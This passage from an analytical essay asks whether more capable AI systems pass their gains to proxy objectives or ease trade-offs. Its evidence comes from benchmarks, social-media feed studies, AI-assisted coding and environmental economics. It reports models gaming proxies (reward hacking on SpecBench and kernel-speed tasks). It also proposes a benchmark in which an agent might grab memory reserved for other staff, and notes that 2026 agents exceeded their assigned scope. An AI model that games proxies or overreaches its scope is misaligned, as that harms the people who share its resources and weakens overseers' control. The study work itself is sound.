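Giving one model more attempts avoids these differences in training. On SpecBench, longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

In an earlier study by the same group, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, three models tried to speed up 43 small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of each program by itself, while the real goal was to train a whole AI model faster. The share of tasks with a faster program exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

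That is roughly what the absorption view predicts, but the two goals don't necessarily compete. A program that accounts for little of the total training time can become much faster without noticeably shortening training, and this counts as hacking in the study. Some edits did make the goals conflict, such as switching off a calculation that training needs. In either case, more steps let a model optimize more thoroughly but give it no new resources to divide between the goals.

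### A benchmark with a contested resource

A better test of the two views would keep the model the same, give it more of some resource, and leave out of the objective something else that needs that resource. For example, an agent could write a program that answers route queries as fast as possible. The program gets faster when it keeps more precomputed routes in memory, and the same server runs a search tool for other staff that slows down when memory is short. The agent can see the search tool, but its instructions mention only route query speed.

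Researchers would run the task on servers with 64 and 256 gigabytes of memory, using the same model, instructions and number of attempts. Suppose the server always reserves 4 gigabytes for the search tool, which acts as a floor. The results might look like one of these rows:

| Behaviour | Left for search tool, 64 GB server | Left for search tool, 256 GB server |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes all the memory it can | 4 GB | 4 GB |
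| Agent leaves a quarter | 16 GB | 64 GB |
| Agent has instructions to value both equally | 32 GB | 128 GB |

The top row shows full absorption. In the middle row, the search tool gains in absolute terms but its share stays the same, and it falls further behind the bottom row, which serves as an estimate of the first-best. The instructions for the bottom row would have to specify how much each program matters.

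The route program must still have a use for extra memory on the larger server. Otherwise the agent might leave some unused only because the proxy had reached its ceiling, as it nearly does on SpecBench. Researchers should also vary the number of attempts separately from the memory, since a longer search might find a way to take the reserved 4 gigabytes. In another version, the two programs could use the same stored data, which would show how much of any gain comes from joint production.

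The agent's developer may have trained it to be considerate towards other programs. That would affect how much memory it leaves on either server, but couldn't by itself explain a difference between the servers, because the same model runs on both. To learn whether stronger models behave differently, a developer could train several sizes of model on the same data with the same rewards and run each on both servers.

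## Field evidence on where gains in capability have gone

Some everyday resources are limited, like the shared memory in that proposed benchmark. A social media feed has only a few places at the top, and people at a software company have only so many hours to check code. AI systems already affect how both are used. But people also choose the objectives, set the limits and decide how to use the gains, so in each case it matters who could have redirected those gains.

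### Twitter's feed

In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger. In the company's own tests, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed, which puts the newest tweets from followed accounts first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, checked whether users also got more of what they wanted to see.

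Over two weeks in February 2023, researchers collected the first ten tweets from each kind of feed for 806 users. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. The table gives the differences between the feeds in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
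|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The results for political tweets fit the absorption view, because the ranking had a fixed ten places and gave them to angrier tweets that users wanted less. Across all tweets, however, users liked the ranking's choices slightly better than the newest tweets, which is a small amount of joint production. The audit did not measure what people would otherwise have done with the extra time they spent on Twitter.

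Milli and colleagues also tried a different proxy, reordering each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much that person wanted to see them and keeping the top ten. Anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because the ranking dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot and the feed did not become more one-sided. The ranking could serve two values that seemed to conflict once it took account of both.

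Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a Twitter-like network, to one of three feeds around the 2024 US election. Ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. The third feed gave less room to extreme and very frequent posters. It reduced exposure to toxic posts compared with the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

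This is good evidence for the relaxation view's claim that the conflict can be mild. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. But platforms don't usually sell enjoyment, and a company that cares mostly about time spent could still have a strong reason to keep ranking by engagement. *Bonsai* (2025), a study of feeds that users design themselves, mentions that when Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

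Twitter's users could switch to the chronological feed, but they couldn't keep the ranking and remove only the hostility. Switching after using the ranked feed may also leave some of its effects in place. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X, as Twitter is now called, to one of the two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. Moving to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off didn't have the opposite effect, which the University of St.Gallen attributes to users still following accounts they had followed while it was on.

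Even replies that object to a post can increase the proxy that a feed algorithm optimizes. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that many Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values, and that the algorithm learns from these replies to show them more such posts. The evidence is consistent with this feedback loop but doesn't establish that replying causes the algorithm to show more of these posts.

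### Twice as many pull requests

A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code, which other developers normally review before somebody merges it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

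The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of this increase. After controlling for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, the researchers estimate that AI use raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat, which suggests that the target did not badly damage quality in the short term, and the share that got merged fell only from 91% to 85%. These results favour the relaxation view, although He and colleagues point out that their checks don't show how valuable the added code was.

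The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These changes did not affect the number that management had promised to double.

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If the percentages cover roughly the same period, the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Human review therefore grew in absolute terms but shrank as a share of all pull requests. Share seems the better measure of whether human review lost out, because a fault in an unreviewed change can do harm however many other changes people have read. But people value review mostly as a way to catch faults, and automated reviewers may catch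 many of them.

Some drawbacks could also take longer to appear than the study lasted. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) summarizes earlier research on open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. The projects sped up only for a while, but they had lasting increases of 30% in warnings from automatic code checks and 41% in a measure of code complexity. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a 2025 Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals linked greater use of AI to faster but less stable software delivery.

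The company's managers were in a good position to redirect the gains, either by requiring a person to read every change or by assigning more of their developers' time to review. They readily paid for more output, and monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. People had set the proxy as a target for other people, so the fall in human review reflects management's choices at least as much as anything the AI tools were optimizing.

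### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With every kind of tool combined, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

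The 180% figure for commits includes agents that work unsupervised, but the 30% figure for releases excludes them because they can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still much more than releases did.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, meaning that more code is a poor replacement for the human work that comes after it. If human effort stays fixed and the output of one stage grows by a factor g, their estimates imply that the output of the next grows by a factor of

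(0.75 · g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The table applies this formula to autocomplete, an early tool that suggests code as a developer types. The last column shows what would happen if the tool could write unlimited code but human effort didn't change.

| Stage | Measured increase | Increase in the model | Increase in the model with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (assumed) | Unlimited |
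| Files changed | 50.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 13.0% | 13.5% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

Increasing code output from about triple to unlimited adds less than half a percentage point to releases. The gains are small because the work that follows writing code hasn't kept up. Writing code isn't taking resources away from releasing it, so the absorption view doesn't describe this well.

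The model is highly simplified, and it fits newer tools less well. Agents that work alongside a developer increased pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, about twice the increase in releases from autocomplete. They seem to help with later stages as well as coding. This favours the relaxation view, since the more capable tools added more to both the amount of code and the finished software. Companies can also add human effort where work piles up. As Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends moving resources to the end of the process.

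The number of software releases is only a proxy for how much useful software is made. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

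Demirer and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding from the rising share of unpopular apps that consumers didn't benefit from finding apps better suited to them. If new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, the number with at least ten ratings would still grow from 8,400 to 11,200. With total use unchanged, people would be spreading it over more apps, and some might have found one they liked better. The researchers do allow that users may need more time to discover new apps, or that too many apps may be competing for the same attention. Nobody in this market can easily increase that attention to redirect the gains.

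### Pollution and farmland

Human economies are the main precedent for the hope that growth will soften trade-offs. In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), the economists Grossman and Krueger compared air and water pollution in countries at different levels of income. Most kinds of pollution got worse as poor countries began to grow and then improved, usually before income reached $8,000 a head in 1985 dollars. They thought the strongest link between income and pollution was that richer people demanded a cleaner environment and got stricter rules, and they didn't consider the improvement automatic.

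The pattern doesn't hold for everything, and economists still dispute how general it is. Emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, fell sharply in many rich countries. Global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising as the world grew richer, although some rich countries have reduced theirs.

Higher crop yields have also had mixed effects. They let farmers grow the same food on less land, but they can also make it profitable to clear more. If yields double and sales rise by 20%, farmers need 40% less land, but if sales rise by 150%, they need 25% more. Sales of a staple grain may grow slowly because people eat only so much of it, while a region that exports soybeans or palm oil worldwide can sell far more without lowering the price much.

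In *Does intensification slow crop land expansion or encourage deforestation?* (2014), Byerlee, Stevenson and Villoria reviewed the evidence and found that better farming technology generally saved land at the global level, while farming that intensified in response to new markets often caused farmland to expand, especially for export crops. They thought technology was unlikely to stop deforestation without stronger protection of natural resources.

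### Who could impose limits

One explanation for these mixed results is that omitted values gained where the people who held them could impose limits or spend the proceeds. This explanation fits pollution well. People who breathed sulphurous air could vote for governments with authority over local power stations, and growth helped them afford cleaner ones. But much of the harm from carbon dioxide falls on people in other countries or later generations, who have no vote where the emissions occur.

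But sulphur dioxide is also cheaper to cut than carbon dioxide. Power stations can filter it out or burn coal that contains less sulphur, while cutting carbon dioxide requires changing much of an economy's energy supply. Political control and low cost went together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed to the improvement. Some rich countries also import goods from places with weaker rules, so their own cleaner air is weaker evidence for the benefits of growth than it appears.

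The explanation fits forests that governments protect. In some places, land also went unused without anyone imposing a limit, because people would buy only so much of the crop. In such cases, as with the recommender whose credit for watch time is capped, a value left out of the objective can gain even if the people who care about it have no power.

The Bluesky experiment on social media was a more direct test because the researchers controlled the ranking. They limited extreme users' influence, and toxic content fell while the platform remained just as enjoyable. Because they assigned people to feeds at random, differences between users are unlikely to explain the result. Access to the ranking, which outsiders rarely have, mattered more here than the proceeds.

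The software company fits this pattern less well. Its managers could set limits and had the proceeds to spend, but the share of changes that people reviewed still fell. Perhaps they thought automated review was good enough, in which case they may have lost little that they valued. Or perhaps they paid less attention to review because their chosen metric didn't include it. People who can redirect the gains will protect a value that the metric omits only if they care about it and notice when it is declining. He and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output.

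Limits on an AI system must also hold when the system itself can search for ways around them. An emissions rule for a power station, by contrast, only has to hold against people, such as the station's owners. In 2026, some AI agents under test went beyond their assigned scope in pursuit of task goals. This resembles, on a small scale, the resource gathering that theorists had predicted.

### Missing comparisons

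To measure how much a more capable system contributed, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, and they couldn't fully observe that in any of these studies. In the Twitter audit, for example, the chronological feed shows what people see when Twitter doesn't rank the tweets in their feed, but the ranking had already influenced whom they followed, and people who tweet may have learned from it that anger gets attention. If so, the chronological feed was angrier than it would otherwise have been, and the audit understated the ranking's effect. Milli and colleagues also surveyed each feed at only one point in time, so they can't say whether the effects on readers lasted.

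The app store data have the same problem, because nobody knows how many downloads new apps would have attracted in 2025 without AI agents. Downloads of new Chrome extensions had already been falling, so flat or falling use doesn't by itself show that the additional apps were worthless.

The effects of the systems are difficult to separate from human choices. At the software company, developers decided when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that person's own earlier output. The estimated average effect of adoption still ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance.

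He and colleagues also tested whether better models raised output, separately from developers' growing experience with AI. They estimated the jump in output after each of three model releases and, as a check, after an invented release in August 2025, when no model came out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the study can't show whether capability, practice or something else that changed at the same time was responsible.

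The relaxation and absorption views both concern what happens when a system becomes more capable while its objective stays the same. In the Twitter and Bluesky comparisons, the ranking objective changed. At the company, the tools, the developers' habits and the review process all changed together. A platform could come closer to isolating the effect of capability by randomly assigning users a stronger or weaker model for predicting engagement, keeping the ranking formula the same, and asking both groups what they wanted to see. This experiment would still miss any effect on what people write, because both groups would read posts by the same authors.
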